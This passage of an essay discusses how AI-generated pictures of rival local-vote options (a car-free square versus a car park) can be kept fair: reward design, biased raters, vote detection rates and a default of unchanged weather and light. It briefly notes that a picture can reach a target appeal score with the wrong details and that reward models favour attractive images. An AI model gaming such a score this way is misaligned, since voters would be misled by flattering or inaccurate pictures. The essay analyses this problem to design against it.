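where *A* and *B* are the scores that the real places would get. The accurate pair now gets 0 and the levelled pair gets −2. Nobody knows *A* and *B* before the town builds anything, but developers could train on completed projects, using the original proposal, a photograph from before and another from after. The model might learn what newly delivered trees look like and how many people use a square on an ordinary day. The photographs would need care, since people tend to photograph and publish places on good days, and towns complete only the options that won. A matching appeal score also isn't enough by itself, because a picture could reach it with the wrong details. The reward should include simple checks, such as counting the twelve trees.

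Human raters don't solve the problem, because their opinions about the options affect how they judge the pictures. Shown a fair pair of pictures, a supporter of the car-free square may think the square looks too bleak, while a shopkeeper who prefers the car park may think the car park looks too crowded. If 70 of 100 raters support the square and the training follows the majority, the model will learn to make the square look a little less bleak. Developers could instead reward only pairs that supporters of each option, counted separately, accept as fair. They would need to recruit people from both sides of many local disputes, and the result might still not suit a dispute in another country. Replacing the raters with an AI judge would introduce that judge's biases, including the bias toward attractive pictures that reward models learn.

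The AI may also not know that its pictures will be used in a vote. An officer may write only "show this square without cars", and a colleague may request the parking picture the next day in a separate conversation. Under OpenAI's new guidance, models should use conversations and memories as evidence of what people intend. That would help if the officer has mentioned the ballot before, but not with the colleague's request if the AI can't see both conversations.

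Guessing whether a request is for a vote works poorly when votes are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to redraw a real place is for a vote, and the AI recognises 90% of those but also suspects a vote in 1% of the others. It will then flag about 11 requests in every 1,000, of which only about one is for a vote. If it answers each with a long questionnaire, it will annoy the ten or so people who aren't holding a vote. A single sentence is short enough to be worth including, such as "If this is for a vote, I can draw the other options to match."

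People can also misstate their purpose. A campaigner who poses as an organiser gets a matching set of pictures, which does little harm. An organiser who claims to be campaigning gets one flattering picture and can put it on the ballot, and the AI cannot prevent that. Residents would have to catch it by reading the requests, if the council publishes them.

The most dependable protection is therefore a default that works whether or not the AI recognises the vote. When someone asks for a change to a photograph of a real place, the AI should keep the weather, light, season and number of people the same unless the request or the proposal changes them. The officer and the colleague, starting from the same photograph, would then both get pictures of a grey morning without mentioning a ballot. The campaigner would get sunshine only by asking for it.
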